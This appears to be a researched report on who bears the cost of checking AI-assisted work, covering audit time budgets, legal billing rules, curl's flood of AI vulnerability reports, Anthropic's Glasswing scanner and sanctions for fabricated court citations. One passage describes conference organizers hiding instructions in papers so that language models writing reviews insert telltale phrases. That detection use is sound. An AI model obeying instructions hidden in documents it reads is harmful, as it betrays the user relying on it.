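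Audit fees have generally been rising. A November 2025 survey of the European market, also reported by The Irish Times, found that average fees had risen in every country but one. In the United States, Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026) puts total audit fees at a record $18.7 billion for the 2025 financial year, even though fewer companies reported fees than in any of the previous 19 years. The average company's total fees rose by 7% to $3.36 million. Some of that increase may come from small companies dropping out of the figures, which raises the average even if no company's fee changes.

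*Audit fees rise by 75% since 2017* (2024), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the average audit fee for UK listed companies rose by 75% between 2017/18 and 2022/23. The rise began before most auditors had generative AI. The article gives weak competition, pressure for better audits and a shortage of new auditors as reasons. Fees that rise for these reasons do not necessarily pay for more hours of checking, but they are evidence against the idea that AI has already led clients everywhere to cut auditors' budgets.

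Other clients are starting to ask, as KPMG did, where the savings from AI are going. Some raised the question in a survey of 95 finance professionals that FERF, an American research foundation, conducted between September 2025 and January 2026 and reported in *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*. Respondents were evenly split on whether AI had improved audit quality. At least one had cut its audit fee by 25–30% by inviting competing bids, then stayed with the same auditor. A client can evidently get a discount that large without AI, and the auditor still has to decide which hours to remove.

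### How auditors respond to tight time budgets

A time budget is the number of hours a firm allots to a task and uses to judge the staff doing it. Audit firms have used time budgets for decades, and the research on how auditors respond to them is the closest long-term record of professionals skipping checks.

According to *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003), a manager or partner usually approves a time budget and a programme of steps for each audit. Staff sign off each step, such as comparing a company's expenses with its receipts, when they finish it. Premature sign-off occurs when an auditor signs off a required step that no other step covers, without completing the work or noting the omission.

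Premature sign-off does more harm than leaving a step openly unfinished, because it leaves a false record of a check. The manager who reviews the file and the partner who signs the audit report may both rely on that record. A step that reads "review the AI's summary" is just as easy to sign without doing the work.

Staff who have 260 hours for a 300-hour audit can also ask for more time, exceed the budget, or work the extra 40 hours and leave them off their timesheets. Working unrecorded hours protects the current audit, but the firm's records then show that 260 hours were enough, so the next budget may be just as tight.

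#### Surveys in Ireland

*Auditor time budget pressure* and *The Operation of Control-Systems in Large Audit Firms* (Otley and Pierce, 1996) report a postal survey of all the audit seniors, who supervise the junior staff on an audit, at three of the six largest firms in Ireland. Of the 260 who took part, about 60% said they had signed off a step prematurely at some time.

Behaviour that could harm the firm, such as premature sign-off and hiding hours, was much more common when auditors saw their budgets as nearly impossible to meet. Otley and Pierce also found that clients' fee expectations affected whether auditors thought they could meet the budget, which suggests how a demand like KPMG's could affect the staff who do the checking.

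Pierce and Sweeney asked 130 second- and third-year auditors many of the same questions in 1999, at four of what were then the five largest firms. The table shows the share who gave each response at least sometimes, except in the last row, which counts everyone who had ever signed off a step prematurely for any reason.

| | Otley and Pierce | Pierce and Sweeney |
|---|---|---|
| Worked harder and recorded all the time | 75% | 93% |
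| Asked for a larger budget and got it | 36% | 33% |
| Worked unrecorded hours in their own time | 54% | 37% |
| Reduced the quality of work to meet the budget | 36% | 19% |
| Had ever signed off a step prematurely | 60% | 72% |

Most who admitted to premature sign-off did it rarely. In the later survey, 48% said "rarely", 21% "sometimes" and 3% more often. Less blatant shortcuts were more common. The shares who took them at least sometimes were 43% for accepting weak explanations from clients, 43% for reviewing documents superficially and 36% for choosing samples that were less likely to cause trouble. Testing such a sample leaves a genuine record of a check, but the check had little chance of finding a problem.

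#### Experiments and later surveys

In the Irish surveys, auditors reported their past behaviour and how tight their budgets felt. Coram, Ng and Woodliff (2004), in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement*, instead ran an experiment, giving auditors cases that varied in time pressure and in the risk that the accounts were wrong. The auditors judged how likely two shortcuts were: accepting doubtful evidence and testing only part of a selected sample.

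Under time pressure, a higher risk of error made auditors less likely to cut the sample but no less likely to take the other shortcuts, according to a later review of the research by Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*. Auditors therefore seem to save time where they expect a check to find little, at least when choosing how much of a sample to test. The experiment did not cover premature sign-off, so it gives no frequency to compare with the Irish figures.

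Gundry and Liyanarachchi gave practising auditors in New Zealand hypothetical cases and a personality questionnaire (*Time budget pressure, auditors' personality type*, 2007). Time pressure, which they classed as high or low, was significantly related to premature sign-off but not to accepting weak explanations from clients. Personality was related to both. Hypothetical cases can show what makes a shortcut more tempting, but not how often auditors take it in real audits.

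Nehme and colleagues surveyed 145 auditors, from trainees to partners, at the four largest firms in the UK. They asked how strongly respondents agreed with statements about auditors in general, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). They did not ask how often respondents took shortcuts, so the survey provides no rate of premature sign-off.

Asked whether auditors sign off steps prematurely under a tight budget, respondents gave an average answer of 3.17, close to the neutral midpoint on a scale where lower scores mean stronger agreement. They mostly rejected the blunter statement that auditors record controls they haven't performed (3.89), but clearly agreed that auditors work unrecorded hours in their own time (2.01). These answers suggest that UK auditors deal with much of the pressure by working unpaid hours, or at least find it easier to admit to unpaid work than to false records.

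One senior manager in the survey traced the pressure to fees, saying some firms "buy" audits by doing them at a loss to gain market share. This problem is much older than AI. Pierce and Sweeney already cited research that linked competitive bids to large fee cuts in the year a company changed auditors.

### How far to trust the auditors' answers

People have reason to understate how often they falsify records. In Pierce and Sweeney's survey, 24% said they signed off steps prematurely at least sometimes, but 60% said auditors in general did. Only 6% thought it never happened. Respondents may have been describing their own behaviour when they answered about others, or they may have overestimated how often their colleagues did it.

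Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing (1997), in *A comparative examination of auditor premature sign-offs*, used a survey method that protects people who admit to it. In a simple version, chance determines whether each person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, and the researcher never learns which. Suppose 70% answer the sensitive question, and the other 30% answer a question to which half the population would say yes. If *p* is the share who have signed off prematurely, then

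share answering yes = 0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × 0.5.

If 69.6% answer yes, *p* is 78%. The researcher can calculate the group's rate, but no single answer incriminates anyone.

Reckers and colleagues report that, with a method of this kind, more than 78% of auditors admitted to premature sign-off, on average almost ten times a year. Auditors who were asked directly reported significantly fewer cases, which is good evidence that ordinary surveys understate the problem.

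The rates also differ widely between countries. Pierce and Sweeney cite one American study in which 75% of auditors said they had never signed off prematurely and a French one in which 92% said so. In their own survey of Irish auditors, 28% said so. The Irish auditors may have taken more shortcuts or been more candid. These differences are too large for any single percentage to represent the whole profession.

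It is also hard to tell how much of this behaviour tight budgets cause. Auditors who cut corners may claim the budget was impossible as an excuse, and a poorly run firm may have both tight budgets and careless staff. In the second Irish survey, fewer auditors than in the first said they reduced quality to meet a budget, but more admitted to signing off prematurely. Pierce and Sweeney concluded that something other than tight budgets was contributing to it.

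Otley and Pierce found that audit managers' leadership style mattered, but the emphasis auditors thought their firm placed on budgets did not. Auditors who considered the firm's review of their work effective reported less premature sign-off. According to Nehme and colleagues, another survey, by Soobaroyen and Chengabroyan (2006), found that premature sign-off increased as budgets tightened but fell when budgets became very tight.

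Auditors also skip steps because they think them unnecessary. *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (Raghunathan, 1991) surveyed staff at the eight largest firms of the time and found that the main reasons for signing off early were lack of time and the belief that a step was not essential. In the UK, *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996) linked similar shortcuts to time pressure, work that seemed unimportant and a belief that the firm tolerated such shortcuts.

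Some of the skipped steps were therefore probably not worth doing. An auditor who thinks a step is not worth doing could ask her manager to remove it from the programme, and 20% of Pierce and Sweeney's respondents at least sometimes got their work reduced this way. If she signs the step off without doing it, nobody else can correct her judgement, and the firm never learns that the step is useless.

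Together, the studies make it likely that tight budgets lead staff to skip some checks, but they don't show how many checks a 14% fee cut would eliminate, and they provide no direct evidence about AI. If AI saves the hours that a client expects, a smaller budget need not be tight. The risk of skipped checks is greatest when a firm sets the budget before it knows how long its staff will need to check the AI's work.

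### What the audit regulator found

Inspections of audit files do not rely on self-reporting. *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* (Ho, 2026) describes a worldwide survey of audit regulators, who found at least one deficiency in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022 but down from 47% in 2014. These figures do not show that AI or tight budgets caused the increase, because an inspector may find poor judgement or missing documents in an audit where nobody skipped a step, and regulators do not choose audits at random.

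To learn whether AI affects audit quality, firms would have to compare results with and without it. In June 2025, a *Thematic Review* by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that none of the six largest firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm had usage targets for certain tools.

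All six firms had procedures for checking that a tool worked before staff used it, though some procedures were less developed and lacked written policies. But testing a tool before release cannot show whether audit teams will use it properly or stop doing other checks because they trust it. A usage target could also reward a team for using a tool that makes its audit worse.

The finding is also older than its publication date, because it rests on answers the firms gave in the second quarter of 2024. At that time, most of the tools were data analysis programs, and the firms used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids. The firms said they wanted to improve their monitoring, and some may have done so since.

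According to a warning on the web version of the FRC's own review, an AI tool converted the text from a PDF, no human verified the result, and readers should use the PDF as the official version. Skipping this check seems sensible, since a conversion error would usually do little harm and readers can consult the original.

In March 2026, the FRC published more detailed advice in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, which covers both AI that generates text and AI agents. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, summarizes the guidance in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* and describes it as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The FRC was not responding to known failures. The human auditor remains accountable for the audit.

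The guidance allows the amount of human review to vary. Less review may be appropriate if a tool does well in tests and staff know how to use it. More may be needed if staff write their own prompts, because the firm's tests of its standard prompts then provide less assurance. Reviewers should have the right expertise and be aware of automation bias. They may need to form their own view before comparing it with the AI's, for example by listing the main risks in a company's accounts themselves.

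The FRC also accepts that a tool that makes more errors can sometimes produce a better audit. If 100 of a company's 10,000 contracts contain an unusual clause, an auditor who reads 60 contracts perfectly has about a 45% chance of finding at least one. An AI that reads all 10,000 and misses 30% of the clauses would find about 70. The AI's audit could still be worse if it misses the kind of clause that matters most.

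This approach lets firms drop checks that are no longer worth their cost, which a fixed rule would not. But the firm that judges how much review is enough also keeps the money it saves by reviewing less. The guidance recommends monitoring how well a tool performs and how this affects audit quality. Without such monitoring, a firm with a fixed fee could cut its review hours in good faith and never find out that it had cut too many.

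One example in the guidance makes checking faster instead of reducing it. An AI tool summarizes a company's board minutes and links each point to its source passage. The links help the auditor catch invented or distorted points but are much less useful for catching omissions, so the example also has the AI include anything that might be relevant.

### Billing for AI-assisted legal work

The American Bar Association, the main national organization of US lawyers, addressed similar questions in July 2024 in Formal Opinion 512, which interprets the association's model rules of professional conduct. The opinion is advisory, and the binding rules are those of each lawyer's state.

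The opinion says that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to give an AI the information for a court document can bill those 15 minutes and the time she spends reviewing the draft, but not the hours that the AI saved. She generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool that she will use for other clients too.

Suppose a document used to take a lawyer ten hours at $400 an hour, for a bill of $4,000. With AI, she spends 15 minutes on the instructions and three hours on the review, so she bills $1,300. Review now makes up 92% of the bill. She is still paid for careful checking under hourly billing, but checking is also the obvious thing to cut for a client who wants a lower bill.

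The opinion also requires flat (fixed) fees to be reasonable. If AI lets a lawyer finish much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. The lawyer who charged $4,000 for ten hours of work may have to lower her price when the work takes just over three hours.

This rule protects clients from paying for work that nobody did, but it makes the fee depend on an estimate of the time the work needs. If the lawyer sets the new fee at $1,300, it covers three hours of review at her usual rate. If the client insists on an 80% discount because "AI did the work", the fee is $800, which covers only an hour and three-quarters. She can do the rest of the review unpaid or skip it, and the client will probably not notice the difference.

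A lawyer who discounts her fee still has the same professional duties. Under the opinion, competence requires her to verify AI output independently before relying on it, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. If she has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate, she may not need to read every remaining contract herself. Legal citations and arguments in documents for a court need a careful check. Managers at a law firm must also set clear policies on AI and make sure staff follow them.

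Under both the opinion and the FRC's guidance, the amount of checking depends on how reliable the tool is and how much harm an error could do. Neither makes the client's budget a reason to check less. A lawyer who follows the opinion should work out how much review a task needs before agreeing to a flat fee, and refuse a discount that would leave too little time for that review.

Clients and regulators will find it harder to tell whether a lawyer has checked an AI assistant's draft in some kinds of legal work than in others. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyers have a reason to look up her citations, and they or the judge may discover a fabricated one within weeks. With a contract, the other side may benefit from a mistake and keep quiet about it. The client may not learn of a missing clause until a dispute arises years later, when it would be hard to trace the omission to an hour of review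 that the lawyer skipped because the fee didn't cover it.

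## Checking costs passed on to the recipients of AI-assisted work

Skipping a check can take up other people's time even if the work turns out to be sound, because they have to check it themselves. Suppose the analyst sends her market memo to eight colleagues without checking its sources, which would have taken her 20 minutes. If all eight rely on the figures and know that nobody has checked them, each may spend 20 minutes doing so. That is 160 minutes in total, a net loss to the firm of 140.

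More often, colleagues trust the memo and deal with a fault only when it causes trouble. Skipping the check then raises the total time everyone spends if

number of recipients × error rate × detection rate × time a fault costs each recipient > time the sender saves.

Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty, a check finds 80% of the faults, and each recipient loses an hour to a fault that gets through. If the analyst skips the check, each recipient loses an extra 4.8 minutes on average. Four recipients together lose about 19 minutes, slightly less than she saves, but five lose 24. If only 2% of drafts are faulty, recipients lose more time than she saves only when there are more than 20 of them.

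Faster drafting also gives people more to read. When a memo took most of a day to write, an analyst had to be fairly sure that her colleagues needed it. Now that she can draft one with AI in three minutes, she may send it even if it is unlikely to do her much good. If eight people each read it for five minutes, they spend 40 minutes in total, however carefully she checked it.

A sender's colleagues can complain or stop reading her memos. Recipients have less protection if they don't know the sender or must read whatever arrives. Courts and clients can be in that position, although they can sometimes make the sender pay.

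### Workslop between colleagues

Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, gave the name "workslop" to AI-made work that looks finished but does little to advance the task, so the recipient has to repair or redo it. The researchers, from the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab, surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in September 2025.

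Of these workers, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. About 40% of the workslop came from colleagues at the same level, while 18% went from staff to managers and 16% from managers to staff.

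BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received workslop. That works out to about $8.9 million a year for 4,000 people, whereas applying it to all 10,000 would give $22 million.

The $9 million also seems to include time that the senders saved. Respondents said they spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes on each incident, which BetterUp describes as about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work. If the recipient spent 111 minutes doing a job that would have taken the sender 91, the company lost 20 minutes, plus whatever time the sender spent on the AI version. With 10 minutes of prompting, the loss is 30 minutes, or 27% of the recipient's time, and the $186 would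 shrink to about $50.

The survey relied on memory. People remember an infuriating report better than a routine one, and they may count an incident from two months ago as last month's. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and how long the job would have taken that colleague without it.

A more serious weakness is that the survey doesn't compare this work with poor work made without AI. Colleagues sent each other careless reports long before chatbots. If someone who used to send a vague two-page note now sends a vague ten-page report, AI accounts for only the extra pages. To find out what AI added, researchers would need to measure all poor work, whether or not it was made with AI, preferably in the same offices before and after people started using AI. The survey is also more than a year old, and AI models have improved a lot since.

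Sending workslop can damage the sender's reputation. Fortune (2025) reported that about half of survey respondents saw colleagues who sent it as less creative, capable or reliable. Among people who work together for years, this risk may restore much of the sender's incentive to check the work. It probably restores less when the sender is the recipient's boss.

### Invented bug reports and curl's bounty

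A stranger has less reputation to lose. A small team maintains curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, which has perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit). By mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post on the blog of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (daniel.haxx.se).

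The average award was therefore about $1,100. Suppose someone spends ten minutes, which he values at $10, asking an AI for a vulnerability and pasting the answer into the form. He makes money if 1% of his reports win an award. But Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several members of a seven-person team. If they spend three hours in total on each report, then at that 1% rate they spend 300 hours for every genuine vulnerability he finds.

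The actual reports in early 2025 were not quite that bad. The project received about two a week. About 20% of them were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for reports that an AI had largely made up, and about 5% identified a real vulnerability.

Stenberg first tried to make senders do more of the checking. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a form that asked whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and the project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

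Invented reports practically disappeared that spring, but the total kept rising. daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts the rate in May at more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%, according to an April post in daniel.haxx.se's *Category Archives*. Since early 2025, confirmed vulnerabilities had risen from about one every ten weeks to about one a week, and other reports from about two a week to about six.

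It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty helped, because AI models improved at about the same time. The continued rise in reports suggests that most senders didn't need money as an incentive. One Thursday in May, the team received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of May 18, 2026. Later that month, he wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and might have to reduce his working hours.

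### Real flaws and too few people to handle them

In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejects the advice he often gets to ignore reports written with AI. He says the reports are typically accurate, though much too long, and that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed. He adds that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months.

A good report can take longer to assess than a bad one. Maintainers can close a report about a nonexistent function as soon as someone looks for the function. If a report correctly describes what happens under a strange combination of settings, they have to work out whether any real program uses that combination and whether an attacker could benefit. Stenberg calls such reports "easy to generate" and "hard to process" in slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He notes that fixing a vulnerability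 is usually quick once the team has confirmed it.

The slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. A company that scans its own code also pays for the review, so it would probably look only at the most serious findings, whereas someone who scans a stranger's code pays only for the scan.

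#### What happened when maintainers asked for everything

Anthropic has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to find vulnerabilities in important software. By October it had found more than 29,000 candidates in open-source code but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then introduced OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects on request and leaves their maintainers to check the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything.

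These maintainers agreed to do the checking and can withdraw, so the cost is not an externality for them. curl joined the service and received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities on November 5. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

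The scanner was right that something was wrong in 91% of its findings, but right that it was a vulnerability in only 11%. Part of the gap arose because curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote that the team might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

The same service sent 372 reports to radare2, a software analysis program that one person maintains as a hobby. The maintainer, pancake, found no false positives among them (*Myths in R2Land*, 2026). The maintainer was testing whether the bugs were real, so this result is more fairly compared with the 91% figure than with curl's 11%.

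An employer gave pancake two weeks of working time, and with the help of several AI models, pancake fixed about 200 of the bugs in four days. A maintainer without such an employer would have had to do this in the evenings. A search for similar bugs then expanded the 372 reports to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates.

Anthropic included proposed patches, but pancake often had to rework them because they fixed a symptom or left similar bugs nearby. Most fixes at curl also took human effort. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two AI models on six complex vulnerabilities and found that they seldom fixed one completely without changing the program's other behaviour. Newer models have since replaced both. pancake's experience suggests that current models can speed up repairs considerably if someone who knows the code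 reviews the patches.

#### Counting the backlog

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities found through Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyzes the November 2 version. Of the 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. Of the rest, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, and had not yet reported 193. Since early September, Anthropic's total findings, most of them not in the ledger, had grown by 11,813, while the number marked fixed had grown by 15.

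VulnCheck's count of fixes is probably too low. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these figures, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 findings for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 findings it lists as reported, compared with about 4% by VulnCheck's count. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products in the same post.

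Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's entries in the two months before the count, so some maintainers had little time to act on them. The figures show that the queue is growing, but not how many flaws will remain unfixed.

They also don't show how much harm the delay does. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Stenberg complains that AI tools find problems that no user has ever run into. Some of the unfinished work may therefore not be worth doing, but maintainers can't know which reports to skip until they have assessed them. curl can't dismiss every low-severity vulnerability either. Each one gets a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue, and if curl refuses to issue one for a real vulnerability, someone else can.

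Senders can spare recipients much of this work by doing more of it themselves. Engineers at Aisle, a security company, used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or individual. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the skilled people who backed up the findings. Aisle's staff have also contributed several dozen code changes. KIberblick's publisher runs a small scanning project that checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That is much better than 12%, though maintainers can handle 120 reports more easily than 5,000.

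### Papers and peer reviews

Academic peer reviewers also check other people's work without pay. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI conferences, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 a year earlier. Reviewers wrote about 75,800 reviews. If each review took four hours, the total was about 150 years of full-time work, and each additional paper adds about 16 hours of work for reviewers.

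AI makes it easier to write another paper, but the field has also grown, so submission totals alone can't show how much of the increase is due to AI. In November 2025, Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, analyzed the ICLR papers and reviews and classified about 1% of the papers and 21% of the reviews as entirely AI-generated. Reviewers seem to have used AI more heavily than authors did, though detectors make mistakes, and a reviewer may have read a paper carefully and used AI only to write up her notes.

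Liang and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated that language models wrote or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. They measured text, while Pangram classified whole reviews, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of growth.

A reviewer who submits an AI review without checking it leaves that work to the authors, who have to answer objections that nobody has thought through. The senior reviewer who decides on the paper may then have to read it closely to find out which objections are sound. If the 21% of reviews that were entirely AI-generated were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have received at least one.

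### Deposits, limits, reputation and bans

Recipients can try to return some of the cost to senders. Suppose curl had kept its bounty but charged a $20 deposit, refunded for genuine vulnerabilities. The careless sender from the earlier example would then need about 2.7% of his reports to succeed to break even, instead of 0.9%. A $200 deposit would raise that to 16%. But curl confirmed about the same share of reports in spring 2026, so the average reporter would have had nothing to gain either.

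When a project pays no bounty, a deposit most burdens people who report flaws as a favour. A volunteer whose report has a 15% chance of confirmation would lose $17 of a $20 deposit on average. Also refunding deposits for reports that turn out to be ordinary bugs would reduce the average loss to about $8, since such reports made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026.

A conference submission fee works in a similar way. For its 2026 meeting, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the authors had another submission. If acceptance is worth $5,000 to the authors, a $100 fee deters only papers with less than a 2% chance of acceptance. The fee covers about $6 for each of the 16 hours of review in the example above. A fee that covered the full cost of review would discourage more weak papers, but also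 good papers by people without grants.

| Response | Who pays | Honest contributors it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit or fee | Senders | Volunteers, students and people in poorer countries |
| Limit on open submissions | Senders who have to wait | People with many good fixes |
| Record of accepted work | Newcomers, who have to build one | People with a first discovery |
| Ban on AI | Senders who admit to using it, and recipients who look for it | People who use AI and check the result |
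| Ending rewards | People who were paid for finding flaws | Independent researchers who need the income |
| Handling reports in public | Volunteers who help, and users whose software stays exposed | Hardly anyone |

curl now uses a limit. In October 2026, after a steep rise in code changes written with AI, it reduced the number that any contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 mentions contributors who paste in long AI-written explanations, and he suspects that some don't understand their own changes. The limit makes them finish one change properly before adding more. It also delays a careful contributor with ten good fixes, and someone with several accounts can probably get around it.

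A reputation requirement that admitted only people with a history of accepted work would be harder to evade, but it would have kept out newcomers who gave curl valuable help. By November 2026, the project had merged code from more than 200 people that year, a record, and many of them were newcomers who seemed to use AI. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026 reports that five newcomers had already contributed at least ten changes each. But because curl lets newcomers contribute, Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing what they send.

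A ban on AI use works best when the recipient can detect violations and the sender has something to lose. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning rejected 497 papers because an author who was also a reviewer had used a language model for reviewing after agreeing not to. The organizers had hidden instructions in the papers under review that led language models to insert telltale phrases into their reviews. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong also lost their papers. The curl project could not copy this approach, because a ban would now exclude nearly every report it receives, including those that identify real vulnerabilities.

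Since October 26, curl has handled vulnerability reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The project has therefore spread some of the work to its volunteers and passed some of the risk to its users, a risk Stenberg considers acceptable because these flaws are not terrible.

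In early December, Anthropic's scanner sent another 25 findings, all of low severity. The team had 19 confirmed vulnerabilities to publish in the coming release, so it postponed the new batch until afterwards, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026.

None of these measures makes the companies that build curl into their products pay for the checking, although those companies benefit from it. Some pay for support contracts, which allow a few maintainers to work on curl full time. In May, Stenberg asked more companies to contribute money so that the project could hire developers to share the work, but he did not expect much to change.

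## Liability, sanctions and insurance

The law lets some people recover losses caused by someone else's carelessness, including clients, opponents in a lawsuit and injured bystanders. Liability shifts the loss to a person or firm that could have prevented it, which brings the private benefit of checking closer to the total benefit. A volunteer who loses an evening to a careless report usually has no way to charge the stranger who sent it.

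### How much of the loss has to come back

If 2% of the AI's drafts are faulty in the example of the analyst's memo, a $30 check by the analyst prevents $80 of damage on average (2% × 80% × $5,000). She checks only if she expects to bear more than 37.5% of the loss ($30 ÷ $80), which is $1,875 of the $5,000. In the original example she bears 10%, so she skips the check.

Making her pay for the whole loss would be more than enough if every fault came back to her. But the client first has to notice the fault, trace it to the memo and decide that a claim is worth the trouble. If the client notices half of all faults, traces 80% of those and makes a claim for half of the ones it traces, she pays for only 20% of them. Full compensation of $5,000 then costs her $1,000 per fault on average, and she still skips the check. Setting aside what she loses without any claim, she checks when

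error rate × detection rate × chance of having to pay × penalty > cost of checking.

| Chance of having to pay | Smallest penalty that makes her check | Penalty that returns the full loss on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,875 | $5,000 |
| 50% | $3,750 | $10,000 |
| 20% | $9,375 | $25,000 |
| 5% | $37,500 | $100,000 |
| 1% | $187,500 | $500,000 |

A very large penalty may therefore deter very little. Courts usually limit ordinary damages to the loss itself, and someone with $50,000 in assets has no more to fear from a $500,000 judgment than from a $100,000 one. Doubling the chance of discovery deters as much in this formula as doubling the penalty, without bankrupting anyone.

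In practice the client would claim against the consulting firm, which then has to give the analyst an incentive to check the memos. If the firm becomes liable but keeps a quota of 28 memos a day, the analyst still has time to check only a quarter of them.

### Fabricated citations in court

Liability should work well for court filings, because an opponent has a reason to look for faults and the signature shows who is responsible. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected court decisions about AI-fabricated material since April 2025. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

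The list covers decisions where a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented content, and a few where AI use was only alleged. Many ended in a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries in October, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyzes 114 US cases up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and agencies involved were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices are common in the United States, so these shares don't show that their lawyers are more careless. But lawyers in small practices tend to lack a colleague who could check a brief. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so, like lawyers on a flat fee,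 they earn nothing extra for an hour of checking.

*Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) used the database to count US cases and penalties up to July 27, 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| US cases | 524 | 668 |
| Filed by people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Filed by lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
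| Cases with a disciplinary referral | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell by half, although Langham describes a continuing crackdown. People without lawyers explain little of the drop, since their share rose only from 59% to 61%. Some courts may not have decided on a penalty by July, but the figures still don't suggest that the average offender now faces a stiffer one.

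Vaquill found a dollar amount in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, or 27%. The median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204. These amounts mix fines with payments to opponents. Courts also imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the cases.

A fine of that size gives a lawyer little reason to check her citations. Suppose one in five of her AI-drafted briefs contains an invented case, and she can always catch it by spending an hour, worth $400, looking up the citations. If she doesn't check, an opponent or judge would discover half of the invented cases, and a court would fine her $3,000 for 27% of those discoveries. Checking would then save her an average of $81 in fines per brief. It would be worth $400 only if each discovery cost her at least $4,000 in total. The expected fine accounts for $810 of that, so the rest has to come from lost clients, the threat of suspension and the embarrassment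 of appearing in a public list.

### What opponents and judges spend

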